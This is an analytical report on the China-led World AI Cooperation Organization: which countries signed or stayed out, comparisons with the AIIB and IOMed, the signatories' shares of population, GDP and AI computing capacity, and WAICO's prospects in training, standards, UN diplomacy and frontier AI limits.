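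The analysts in Sun Media's report disagree more about the drawbacks of joining than about the benefits. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks membership could give Singapore more say over AI standards if WAICO does substantive work and operates independently. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thinks joining could help Singapore obtain technology it cannot develop itself and depend less on the United States and its partners. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has said that incompatible standards would be a problem for local companies.

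Chong's condition gives Singapore a good reason to wait, because nobody can judge an organisation's independence before it has a Secretariat. But if Singapore waits, the first members may start on standards without it, and influence over standards is the main benefit Chong expects from joining.

The report also raises the possibility of American technology sanctions, which would go further than the US draft letter's threat that countries would lose their place in an American-led coalition. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news outlet, noted in August that Washington had not sent the letter and that it was not a binding decision, but said countries relying on American technology could face export controls. Even a small risk of tighter chip controls would be a serious concern for Singapore, which has many data centres and American technology companies.

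Dylan Loh, who studies foreign policy at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU), said that China and the US had applied pressure before but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly", according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026). Public pressure makes a quiet compromise harder, because either accepting or declining China's invitation would look like taking sides.

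### The other seven

For the other seven countries, existing commitments are a guide to possible motives but do not establish what their governments were thinking.

The Philippines has the clearest reason to stay out. It is a US treaty ally, and its ships regularly confront Chinese ships in the South China Sea. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, 76.8% of Philippine respondents said they would choose the United States over China if forced to, and 55% expected relations with China to worsen, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica*. The government also plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila under Pax Silica, though farmers' groups and left-wing politicians oppose the project.

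Argentina's President Javier Milei has centred his foreign policy on friendship with the United States. He turned down an invitation to join BRICS weeks after taking office in December 2023. Mexico sends more than four-fifths of its exports to the United States. A new agreement with China in the summer of 2026 would have been badly timed for Mexico, which had raised tariffs on many Chinese goods to as much as 50% that January, ahead of a review of its trade agreement with the United States and Canada.

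Turkey belongs to NATO, the OECD and GPAI, but it applied to join BRICS in 2024, so membership of Western bodies does not stop it from seeking to join non-Western ones. Thailand is a US treaty ally that became a BRICS partner in 2025 and is seeking OECD membership. Egypt belongs to BRICS and receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Nigeria's absence is the most surprising, because it has the weakest ties to the United States on AI of the seven and has borrowed heavily from China.

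### Alignment with Washington or distance from both powers?

Alignment with the United States explains the absence of the Philippines and Argentina well, and that of the UAE and Mexico fairly well, though the alignment of the last two is closer to dependence than loyalty. It is a weaker predictor across all countries outside the OECD. By the July ceremony, ten of these countries had joined Pax Silica: Argentina, El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Only Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai. About a quarter of the other countries outside the OECD signed, and at that rate two or three of the ten would have signed. With so few countries, the difference could easily be chance.

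The timing also weakens the idea that American threats kept these countries out in July. In January, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for partners that worked with China, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). The draft letter telling them to choose became public only in August, so it may discourage later signatures but cannot explain the absences at the ceremony. Export licences could have had an effect even without the letter.

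India, the UAE, Argentina, Singapore and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, which they would probably have avoided if they were reluctant to join any body led by one power. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria, Turkey, Mexico and Thailand stayed out of both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, but some of them may never have been invited to Pax Silica, which seeks partners with chips, minerals or money to invest.

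Eight of the 11 states, all but Argentina, Mexico and Nigeria, were founding members of the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, so a general reluctance to join China-led bodies does not easily explain their absence either. The bank offered loans and contracts, while WAICO had no budget to show them in July.

Wariness of dependence may yet matter more. Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, argues that many governments already worry about relying too much on the United States, and he doubts that Trump's policies will last, according to GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances* (2026). A government that shares these concerns could join WAICO to balance its American ties, as Gomez suggests for Singapore, or stay out of both camps.

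It is at least as plausible that Egypt, Nigeria and Thailand stayed out because they had no obvious reason to join before they knew what membership would require of them.

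## How does the membership compare with earlier organisations founded by China?

WAICO's membership is much closer to that of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) than to that of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Four G7 members and 14 EU members helped found the Chinese-led AIIB in 2015, against American advice. China launched IOMed in Hong Kong in 2025, and no G7 or EU member has signed its convention.

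| Organisation | Year | Founding members | G7 members | EU members | Signature to entry into force | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB | 2015 | 57 states | 4 | 14 | 6 months | Shares, votes on lending and access to loans |
| IOMed | 2025 | 33 states at the signing | 0 | 0 | 3 months | A vote and the right to name mediators |
| World Data Organization | 2026 | Over 200 companies, institutes and other bodies | Not applicable | Not applicable | No treaty | Training, research and contacts |
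| WAICO | 2026 | 38 states | 0 | 0 | Not in force after 4½ months | A vote and help in obtaining AI |

The bank's four G7 founders were Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Britain was still in the EU in 2015, so all four are also among the 14 EU founders.

### The bank that American allies joined

The AIIB, based in Beijing, lends money for roads, power lines and other infrastructure. It started with an authorised capital of $100 billion, according to Orujova's *Azerbaijan inks agreement for AIIB* (2015). AIIB's *50 Countries Sign the Articles of Agreement* (2015) reports that 50 of the bank's 57 prospective founders signed the treaty on 29 June 2015. The other seven, including Denmark, Poland and South Africa, had asked for more time, according to tralac's *AIIB nears completion but China's global leader status remains in question*. All seven signed by the end of the year.

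The Obama administration doubted that the bank would match the World Bank's governance and environmental standards, and it lobbied allies to stay out. Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would apply anyway, less than three weeks before the deadline for becoming a founder. An American official complained to the Financial Times about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy followed Britain within a week. Australia and South Korea also became founders, but the United States and Japan never joined.

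Britain and South Korea gave economic reasons for joining the bank. Britain's Treasury described it as a chance for Britain and Asia to invest and grow together, and the government also wanted London to become a leading centre for trading China's currency. South Korea hoped its companies would win infrastructure deals. The finance ministers of France, Germany and Italy put more weight on the bank's rules and promised to work for high standards of governance, social and environmental protection, and procurement. Their countries joined in time for the last rounds of negotiation on the treaty.

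The bank gives more votes to members that put in more money:

votes = an equal share of the basic votes + one vote per share + 600 votes for a founder

The basic votes make up 12% of the total, and each share costs $100,000. Based on the original subscriptions of all 57 founders, China had about 26% of the votes. India, the second largest shareholder according to the Embassy of India in Beijing, had 7.5%, Germany 4.2% and the Maldives 0.3%. The most important decisions, such as electing the president, need the support of two-thirds of the members, who must together hold three-quarters of the votes. China can therefore block these decisions on its own, which tralac called a de facto veto. The 14 EU founders had about a fifth of the votes, so they could block the same decisions if Australia and South Korea joined them.

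China also needed other rich countries to start the bank. The treaty required ratification by at least ten signatories holding half of the shares, and China had only 30%. When the treaty took effect on 25 December 2015, 17 signatories with 50.1% of the shares had ratified it, according to AIIB (2016). Germany, Britain, Australia and South Korea held about 15 percentage points of that. WAICO's agreement requires three ratifications, from states of any size, so China can bring it into force without any Western government.

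The bank opened in January 2016. States that did not sign in 2015 may apply to join if they belong to the World Bank's main lending arm or the Asian Development Bank, according to the bank's investor filing on CapEdge. Canada joined in 2018, and Belgium and Greece in 2019. By November 2025 the bank had 110 members, including 12 that had not finished joining, according to Wikipedia.

Some founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank took a long time to ratify its agreement. Brazil signed in 2015 but did not complete its membership until November 2020, after cutting its planned subscription from about $3 billion to $5 million. It may also be slow to ratify the WAICO agreement, although WAICO will presumably cost it much less.

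### The International Organization for Mediation

IOMed mediates disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies. Its mediators help the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one. At the ceremony in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, 33 of the 85 countries represented signed the convention, according to *The Signing Ceremony of the Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Attendance was a poor guide to support there too. For example, Switzerland's foreign minister gave a speech, but Switzerland did not sign.

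The convention took effect on the thirtieth day after the third ratification, according to AALCO's *Signing Ceremony of the Convention*. China, Nicaragua and Venezuela were the first three states to ratify it, and it took effect on 29 August 2025, according to IOMed's *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation Enters* (2025). When IOMed began work on 20 October, it had eight contracting states (those that have agreed to be bound) and 37 signatories, according to IOMed's *The Inauguration of the International Organization for Mediation Headquartered in Hong Kong* (2025).

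Vice Foreign Minister Hua Chunying called this speed unprecedented in the history of international organisations, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *International Organization for Mediation Officially Inaugurated* (2025). The low ratification threshold made that speed much easier to achieve. The UN Charter needed 29 ratifications in 1945 and still took effect within four months.

WAICO is gaining ratifications more slowly than IOMed did, though both agreements require three. Less than five months after its signing ceremony, IOMed had eight contracting states and had begun work, while WAICO had two known ratifications after a similar period. China ratified the IOMed convention within two months but took almost four to ratify the WAICO agreement. Nicaragua and Venezuela have signed both, so either could plausibly provide the third ratification WAICO needs.

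The two organisations otherwise have similar structures. IOMed also has a council and a secretariat, seeks consensus before voting, and gives each member one vote (Ji Xiaoxue, 2025, *《关于建立国际调解院的公约》谈判过程与焦点*). Ji was a senior legal officer in the office that prepared IOMed's convention. One difference is that the EU could join IOMed in its own right, because the convention admits regional integration organisations as well as states, but it has not done so.

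### How many IOMed signatories also signed in Shanghai?

IOMed's *Basic Documents* lists 47 signatories as of late November 2026. Of the 29 states that signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, 21 are on that list. So are four of the eight that signed at the end of July, which brings the overlap to 25 of 37. If the unidentified 38th founding member has also signed the IOMed convention, the overlap is 26 of 38.

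The overlap is far larger than chance would produce. No OECD member signed either treaty. Among the other countries, just over half of those that signed the IOMed convention also signed the WAICO agreement, compared with about one in nine of those that had not. Some countries may have signed the IOMed convention after July 2026, so the list does not always show which treaty a country signed first. But 17 of the 25 signed the IOMed convention in Hong Kong on the first day, more than a year before the ceremony in Shanghai.

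The 12 states that signed the WAICO agreement but not the IOMed convention are Brazil, Brunei, Georgia, Lesotho, Malaysia, Oman, Russia, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Vietnam and Zambia. Eight of them are flawed democracies or hybrid regimes in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Of the 25 states that signed both, only Indonesia, Kenya and Serbia are in those categories, though Dominica, which the index does not cover, is also a democracy. WAICO has therefore attracted several large or fairly democratic states that IOMed has not, perhaps because more governments want help with AI than want a new place to settle disputes.

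As far as is known, the other 22 IOMed signatories have not signed the WAICO agreement. They include Nigeria and Angola, which therefore have no general objection to joining Chinese-led organisations. Many of the rest are small states such as Nauru and Vanuatu, whose few diplomats may have had more urgent work.

Signing the IOMed convention commits a state to little. Only 18 of the 47 signatories had ratified it by late November 2026, and Sierra Leone had joined without signing first. Members can also exclude many kinds of disputes. Cuba excluded disputes over its territory and natural resources, and all commercial and investment disputes between a state and foreign nationals. That leaves little for IOMed to mediate for Cuba, which probably cared more about goodwill towards China or a seat on the council than about mediation.

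Non-members may also use IOMed's services on request, according to CMS's *Thirty-three countries sign Convention to launch the International Organization for Mediation*. Members also get a council seat and the right to name mediators from among their own citizens. This has some value because developing countries have long had few people in such posts. Ji cites World Bank figures showing that 65% of the arbitrators and conciliators in the bank's investment cases from 1966 to 2024 came from Western Europe or North America.

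China used the term "founding member" as loosely for IOMed as it does for WAICO. Its foreign ministry said the 33 states became founding members by signing, but the convention also requires them to ratify it within a set period. For most states, the deadline is two years after the convention's entry into force, according to the text published by the National Assembly of Serbia.

### The World Data Organization

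The World Data Organization, which opened in Beijing on 30 March 2026, is a non-governmental group set up by organisations and individuals, according to w.media's *World Data Organization launched in Beijing*. SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* compares it to the World Trade Organization, but the WTO's members are governments and customs territories.

CGTN counted more than 200 members from over 40 countries, including companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations. Almost 70% are companies, according to SESEC. At least one British business group, the 48 Group Club, has joined, but its membership is not evidence of the British government's attitude. The organisation had not published a full list of members at its launch, so it is unclear how many are Western or how many are foreign branches of Chinese companies.

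### Did the bank simply have more to offer?

The bank had far more money than WAICO. It also offered contracts and votes in return for capital, but these explain the difference in appeal less well than they first seem to.

The bank's founding treaty forbids it to limit purchases to particular countries, so companies from non-members such as the United States and Japan can compete for work it finances. South Korea and others may still have expected membership to bring their companies better information and contacts. European governments were also interested in business with China outside the bank, as Britain's plans for London showed.

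The bank's voting rules also gave the Europeans less weight than WAICO's rule of one vote per member would have. Under that rule, the bank's 14 EU founders would have had about a quarter of the votes instead of a fifth, and China's share would have fallen from 26% to less than 2%. Western governments joined a bank in which China had a veto, so China's formal power is a weak explanation for their absence from WAICO.

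A better explanation is what the votes control. Directors at the bank help decide on loans worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and members own part of the bank. Germany therefore had a reason to pay in some $900 million over several years and then monitor how the bank used it. Neither WAICO nor IOMed gives a rich country a comparable stake.

China also had more reason to make concessions to rich countries in 2015, because it needed their capital. The AIIB's first president was Chinese, but its first five vice-presidents came from Britain, Germany, India, Indonesia and South Korea. At IOMed, the chair of the council, the secretary-general and the deputy secretary-general are all from mainland China or Hong Kong. The IOMed convention was negotiated by 19 mostly developing countries without Western governments, so any Western government that wanted to shape the rules, as France, Germany and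 Italy did in 2015, would have been too late.

### Did worse relations with China keep the West away?

The other explanation is that political relations between China and the West have worsened. In 2015, the British government spoke of a "golden decade" in relations with China and gave Xi a state visit. Since then, the West and China have argued over Hong Kong, Xinjiang, technology and trade, and in 2021 the EU and China imposed sanctions on each other's officials. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 damaged relations further, because China kept buying Russian oil and gas and supplying goods that Russia's arms industry could use.

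Worsening relations with China have affected the bank too. Canada suspended official dealings with it in June 2023, after the bank's Canadian communications chief resigned and said the Communist Party dominated it. The bank rejected the accusation. The European founders were still members at the end of 2025, although their relations with China had also worsened. This suggests that a government will belong to an organisation it finds useful despite poor relations with China, although leaving a bank that holds a government's money is harder than declining to join a new organisation.

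In March 2019 Italy became the only G7 member to join the Belt and Road Initiative, and it left in December 2023. American pressure and colder relations probably contributed, and Italian ministers also complained that the programme had not brought the exports they had hoped for.

Comparing the bank with WAICO cannot show which explanation is right, because the bank offered more and also opened when relations were better. Adding IOMed to the comparison does not help, because it, like WAICO, offered few benefits and was founded when relations were poor. Western states also had less reason to join IOMed because the World Bank and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already offer ways to settle such disputes.

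The International Bamboo and Rattan Organisation, which is older and much smaller, provides a little evidence for the political explanation. It opened in Beijing in 1997 with Canada as one of its nine founders, and it offers no loans. Relations between Canada and China were good at the time. But Canada had also funded the research network from which the organisation grew, so it may have joined more because of its interest in bamboo research than because of its relations with China.

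Because of the bank's experience, money is the slightly better supported of the two explanations. If WAICO set up a large fund for data centres and gave contributors a say in how to spend it, Western governments' response would be a much better test.

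## How far can a body with these members reach?

The 37 states known to have signed the WAICO agreement have about 41% of the world's people, a quarter of its economic output and little more than a tenth of its AI computing capacity. China accounts for most of that output and nearly all of the group's advanced AI. WAICO can therefore do much more in training and technical standards than in anything that requires control over the most capable models.

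### The signatories' share of the world

The table uses UN population estimates for 2023 and IMF estimates of GDP for 2025, at market exchange rates. The land figures leave out Antarctica. The two AI rows are much rougher than the others.

| Measure | The 29 | The 37 | The 29 without China | The 37 without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 37% | 41% | 19% | 23% |
| Land area | 39% | 42% | 32% | 35% |
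| GDP | 24% | 25% | 8% | 9% |
| AI computing capacity added since 2022 | 10–15% | 10–15% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Notable AI models released in 2024 | About a quarter | About a quarter | None or almost none | None or almost none |

The China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange, cited by SESEC, put the 37 at nearly half of the world's territory and population. The UN data give 3.29 billion people, or 41%, and the land share is 42%, so "nearly half" is somewhat high for both. If the unidentified 38th founding member were Nigeria, the most populous plausible candidate, the population share would rise from 41% to only 43%, whereas India would have raised it to 58%.

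The economic share is lower because most signatories are poor. China produces about two-thirds of the group's GDP. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises the share of the 37 to roughly 35% of world output, but Nvidia doesn't charge less for chips in those countries, so market exchange rates are a better guide to what these governments can buy. By comparison, the G7 and EU states have about 13% of the world's people and just over half of its GDP.

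### AI capacity

About 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the American research group Epoch AI. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China. The other 36 signatories share the remaining 18% with Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states, so they probably have under 5%, much of it in Malaysia.

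Other estimates for China are similar. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes it will grow to about 15% by 2031. The Stanford report that Quartz cited gave the United States and China a combined nine-tenths, compared with 82% in Epoch AI's figures. One possible reason for the difference is that American companies own many chips in other countries, so counting by owner gives a higher American share than counting by location.

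Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November comparison by Epoch AI's Ben Cottier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, and the site cost $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024, a Google site in Nebraska, had about the same capacity as Horinger, and the record has doubled every seven months since.

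Comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, but the United States has added only about seven times as much capacity as China nationwide. The single-site ratio may matter more to a company that needs one huge site to train a model, while a government that wants to run many smaller services can use capacity spread over several places.

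China's chip industry is further behind than its data centres. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Smuggling has made up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

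Model training is at least as concentrated. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models as of August 2026. Stanford counted 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China in 2024.

Among the other signatories, Russia has the strongest record of training its own large models. Sber, its biggest bank, makes GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex makes YandexGPT. Malaysia's YTL has built a Malay-language model called ILMU. Elsewhere, developers have mostly adapted foreign models. Kazakhstan's KazLLM and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, for example, both started from models published by American companies. Adapting a model is a sensible way to get one that works in Kazakh or Javanese, but it relies on someone else to do the expensive initial training.

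Several signatories matter in the chip supply chain. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, and Intel has one of its largest assembly plants in Vietnam. China refines most of the world's rare earths, Myanmar mines some of the scarcest, and Indonesia is a leading producer of the tin used in solder. But the steps that are hardest to replace take place outside the member states. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). TSMC depends on Dutch lithography machines, and the best memory chips come mainly from South Korea.

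### Capacity building

Capacity building suits these members best. Courses for officials and engineers need teachers, money and students. China could supply the teachers and money without Western help, and dozens of other countries in WAICO could send students.

The courses could also start quickly. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads an AI training centre at a Kenyan university, said he expected the work to go faster because his university, his country and Fudan University already belong to a UN-supported network for AI capacity building. His interview appears in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), a collection of interviews from the Shanghai conference. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee at the World Intellectual Property Organization, liked that China had promised a specific number of training places, because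 it "will have to be met". The interviews come from a Chinese state broadcaster and contain only praise, but both men give practical reasons for it.

Using AI takes far less hardware than leading the field. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and cooling. At that price, a national centre with 1,000 of them would cost about $80 million. It would draw about two megawatts and could run a good open model for a large civil service. A small site would probably cost more per chip, but $80 million is only about 0.3% of Zambia's yearly GDP. For most signatories, then, the size of the sum is less of an obstacle than WAICO's lack of a budget to pay it and the more urgent bills facing their own treasuries.

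China has few chips to spare for such centres. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China's shortage will get worse because demand there is growing so fast. It also warns that large American chip sales to China would let Chinese companies build data centres worldwide that compete with American ones. The think tank supports export controls, so it has reason to stress the danger, but if its argument is right, China can't build many of these centres without those sales. WAICO's members will probably get courses, free models and finished applications well before large Chinese data centres.

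Some of the needs are also more basic. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, and a course in machine learning won't change that. China's power and telecoms companies could help, but they were already winning contracts for such work without WAICO.

### Technical standards

WAICO's membership may matter more here than its small share of AI capacity suggests, because a standard can spread without any rule that requires it. Suppose a health ministry buys a system for reading X-rays that stores images and results in a certain format. The hospitals' next purchases have to work with that format, so local engineers learn it and companies that want the ministry's business adopt it. After a few years everybody uses the format, and the national standards body makes it the official standard. Neighbouring countries may then choose the same format so that their hospitals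 can exchange records.

WAICO could help by introducing the first supplier through its matching platform and by recommending the format to other members through its working groups. Neither step requires a binding vote. If the 37 countries set the same purchasing requirements, they would form a market with a quarter of the world's GDP. Without China, the share would be 9%, which is still large enough for most companies to adapt a product for these buyers, but not to redesign it for all their customers.

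Digital television shows how this can succeed or fail. Brazil chose a version of Japan's broadcasting standard in 2006, and most of South America followed, largely because Brazil was a large neighbouring market. Cuba, Laos, Cambodia and Pakistan adopted China's standard, and all four have now signed the WAICO agreement. But most African countries chose the European standard, and the Chinese company StarTimes built many of their networks to that standard. Countries can buy from China without adopting Chinese specifications, particularly where governments in their region have already agreed on something else.

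The formal route is through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A draft ISO standard passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, so Lesotho's would count as much as Germany's. But only countries that join the relevant committee take part, and many poorer ones can't spare the engineers. Paying for 20 such countries to send delegates would cost little and could influence drafts more than declarations would. WAICO has not announced plans to do this, but it would fit both its capacity-building and standards functions.

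Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, wrote that WAICO underscores Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. That ambition is normal for a country with a large technology industry, and American and European companies have long shared it. China also has other channels, including the SCO. In its 2025 text on AI, published by Geopolitechs, the SCO calls for coordinating standards and invites its banks to help fund AI projects. WAICO's advantage over the SCO is in Africa and Latin America, where the SCO has no members.

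The largest obstacle is that most AI developers already write software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes work. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an article from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train some. It suggests that the global industry could eventually centre on China instead of the United States. Huawei's low output makes that unlikely soon. For the next few years, Chinese influence on the other members will probably come through models and applications, which can run on anybody's chips.

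### A common position in the United Nations

All 37 belong to the United Nations, where they make up 19% of the General Assembly. A simple majority takes 97 votes if every state votes for or against, so the signatories would need 60 more. Those votes can come from the Group of 77, a caucus of 134 developing countries that includes 29 of the 37 and often negotiates together with China. WAICO could draft a position and persuade the Group of 77 to adopt it, turning 37 votes into a majority.

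The organisation has little support left to win on AI for development, however. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, with American support and more than 140 sponsors. The signatories did not need an organisation to achieve this, and the resolution was non-binding and provided no money.

The signatories have split on harder subjects. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia and Belarus voted against it, China and Iran abstained, and Brazil and South Africa voted in favour. This split may be one reason the drafters left military AI out of WAICO's mandate. The 2022 vote condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine divided the future signatories even more, with 13 in favour, two against, 17 abstaining and five not voting. A group this mixed can agree that poor countries need more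 computers, but it would have much more trouble agreeing on surveillance or political speech.

A voting bloc would also have limited influence in the UN's two new AI bodies. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting that ends with a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated text, so a bloc cannot win a vote there. The scientific panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality. It reports on evidence and does not prescribe policy.

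Magliveras thinks WAICO could gain influence because the UN bodies are weak. He notes that they cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. He suggests that if WAICO wrote its own rules, the UN might invite it into the Global Dialogue, and its work might become a cornerstone of any legal instrument that the scientific panel drafted. An invitation is realistic, since international organisations regularly obtain observer status at the General Assembly, as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank did in 2018. But it is unrealistic to expect a treaty draft from a panel of scientists with no power to prescribe policy. Governments would draft it themselves, and a bloc with a prepared text would then have an advantage.

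The signatories had no chance to try any of this in 2026 because the Dialogue held its first session the week before they met in Shanghai. They do not appear to have issued a joint position on the UN's AI work since then.

### Limits on frontier AI

The organization is least able to limit frontier AI. A government can limit what a company trains if it has jurisdiction over the company or controls something the company needs, such as chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all 37 signatories agreed on a strict limit, it would apply to Chinese developers, a few Russian ones and hardly anyone else with enough chips to exceed it.

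China doesn't need a treaty to restrain its own companies. Xi said in his July speech that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). But a Chinese limit that left American companies free would widen the gap with the United States that Beijing wants to close, so a serious limit would have to start with a deal between Washington and Beijing. An episode of a discussion series from Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, raised the question of whether the two countries could engage with each other through WAICO. They are more likely to use bilateral talks, given the American campaign against the organisation.

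Members could put pressure on AI companies by barring models that fail a safety test from their markets. The EU's AI Act works partly this way. But leading American companies already don't offer their models in China, Russia or Iran, so they would lose nothing there. The remaining signatories have less than 7% of world GDP and would cut themselves off from useful products. Few of them have the staff to test the models.

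Malaysia could matter more than its size suggests, because any agreement that limits training by tracking chips would need accurate records from the countries that chips pass through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A WAICO standard for customs records could help close such gaps, but China would have to support a measure that made it harder for its own companies to get chips. It has no reason to do so unless the United States offers something in return.

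WAICO could still do useful safety work below that level. Members that use the same Chinese open models could share reports of failures, for instance when a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili. The developer might never discover such a fault by testing in Chinese or English. Sharing reports requires neither chips nor power over American companies, and Article 2 gives WAICO a mandate for it.

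### Rival, complement or coordinating forum?

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues placed WAICO among other AI bodies and considered three descriptions of what it might become: a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, and a forum where developing countries coordinate. They preferred the third, which they called "a caucus with an address".

The agreement gives little support to the view that WAICO is a rival to existing bodies. That view rests on competitive regime creation, a theory from the study of international organisations in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of an old one instead of trying to change it from inside. SESEC similarly calls WAICO a developing-country-oriented counterpart to GPAI. But the agreement does not require any state to leave another body, and one of WAICO's functions is to cooperate with other organisations.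 Most signatories were never in GPAI, so WAICO did not draw them away from it.

WAICO and the Western bodies could still compete over standards, or for the attention of ministers with small staffs. Since July, the behaviour that most resembles rivalry has been Washington's draft letter, which would make countries choose sides. If many partners believed the threat, WAICO would become more of a rival than its text makes it.

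China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. In 2025 it called its proposal a "useful supplement" to the UN and other mechanisms, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). One of WAICO's functions under the agreement is to promote convergence with the UN's process. China's wider plan for AI governance, published in full in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an international public good and supports the UN's dialogue and scientific panel. Since then China has done nothing obvious to weaken either body, whereas the United States voted against appointing the panel.

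Some UN officials would welcome a link with WAICO. Golestan Sally Radwan, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, said in the Shanghai interviews that "we very much hope to be invited to participate". Her remark shows that her agency had no role in WAICO at its launch.

Where China spends its money would be a better test of WAICO's relationship to the UN than speeches. UN Secretary-General Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI. China can pay into such a fund, where other governments would share control over the spending, or pay for similar work through WAICO or its own ministries. The more it favours the last two, the less WAICO will look like a supplement to the UN. The centre and the 100 projects that Xi offered the SCO's members in the autumn were Chinese programmes, which is a small sign that China prefers to work outside the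 UN.

The third description fits the list of signatories best. They are mostly developing countries with equal votes, and their shared interests lie in access to technology. But the UN already has a coordinating forum for this subject, the Group of Friends for AI capacity building, which China and Zambia set up in New York in December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 countries came to its first meeting, and it requires no dues or ratification. To be more useful to its members than this group, WAICO would have to offer something the group can't, such as permanent staff, projects or a standards programme.

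WAICO has done too little since July for any of the three descriptions to fit well. It has no Council to coordinate positions and no programme to compete with or supplement anyone else's. So far, members have seen a set of Chinese offers and a treaty that two governments are known to have approved. Judging by the treaty's text and the membership, WAICO will most likely become a coordinating forum if members other than China take an active part. If they leave the work to China, it will more likely become a channel for Chinese aid and exports, headed by an international council.

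### Would members come to depend on Chinese technology?

SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether its openness will produce real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". A government might accept a cheap system, build its services around it, and later find that it can't afford to leave. The supplier can then raise prices or delay repairs, and its government may gain leverage in a dispute.

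Telecoms show how expensive it can be to leave a Chinese supplier. When the United States ordered its small phone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, its regulator put the cost at almost $5 billion, even though Huawei's share of the American market was tiny. Many African networks rely on Huawei far more heavily, and no African government could pay a bill like that.

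The risk depends on the technology. A government that downloads an open model can keep using its copy whatever happens in Beijing, and can replace it within weeks if the software that uses it is well designed. The model may still have hidden faults or follow Chinese censorship on some subjects. A cloud service is harder to leave because the provider holds the data and runs the machines. A data centre full of Huawei chips is harder still to replace because the software, spare parts and staff training are all specific to Huawei's system.

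The usual reply is that members can buy from several suppliers, as many already do. Kazakhstan runs its national supercomputer on American chips, and Malaysia hosts data centres for both American and Chinese companies. Nvidia provides over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, so most countries that depend on a foreign supplier today depend on an American one. For them, a Chinese alternative reduces the risk, at least at first. Huawei also makes too few chips to make many countries dependent on its hardware soon, even if it wanted to.

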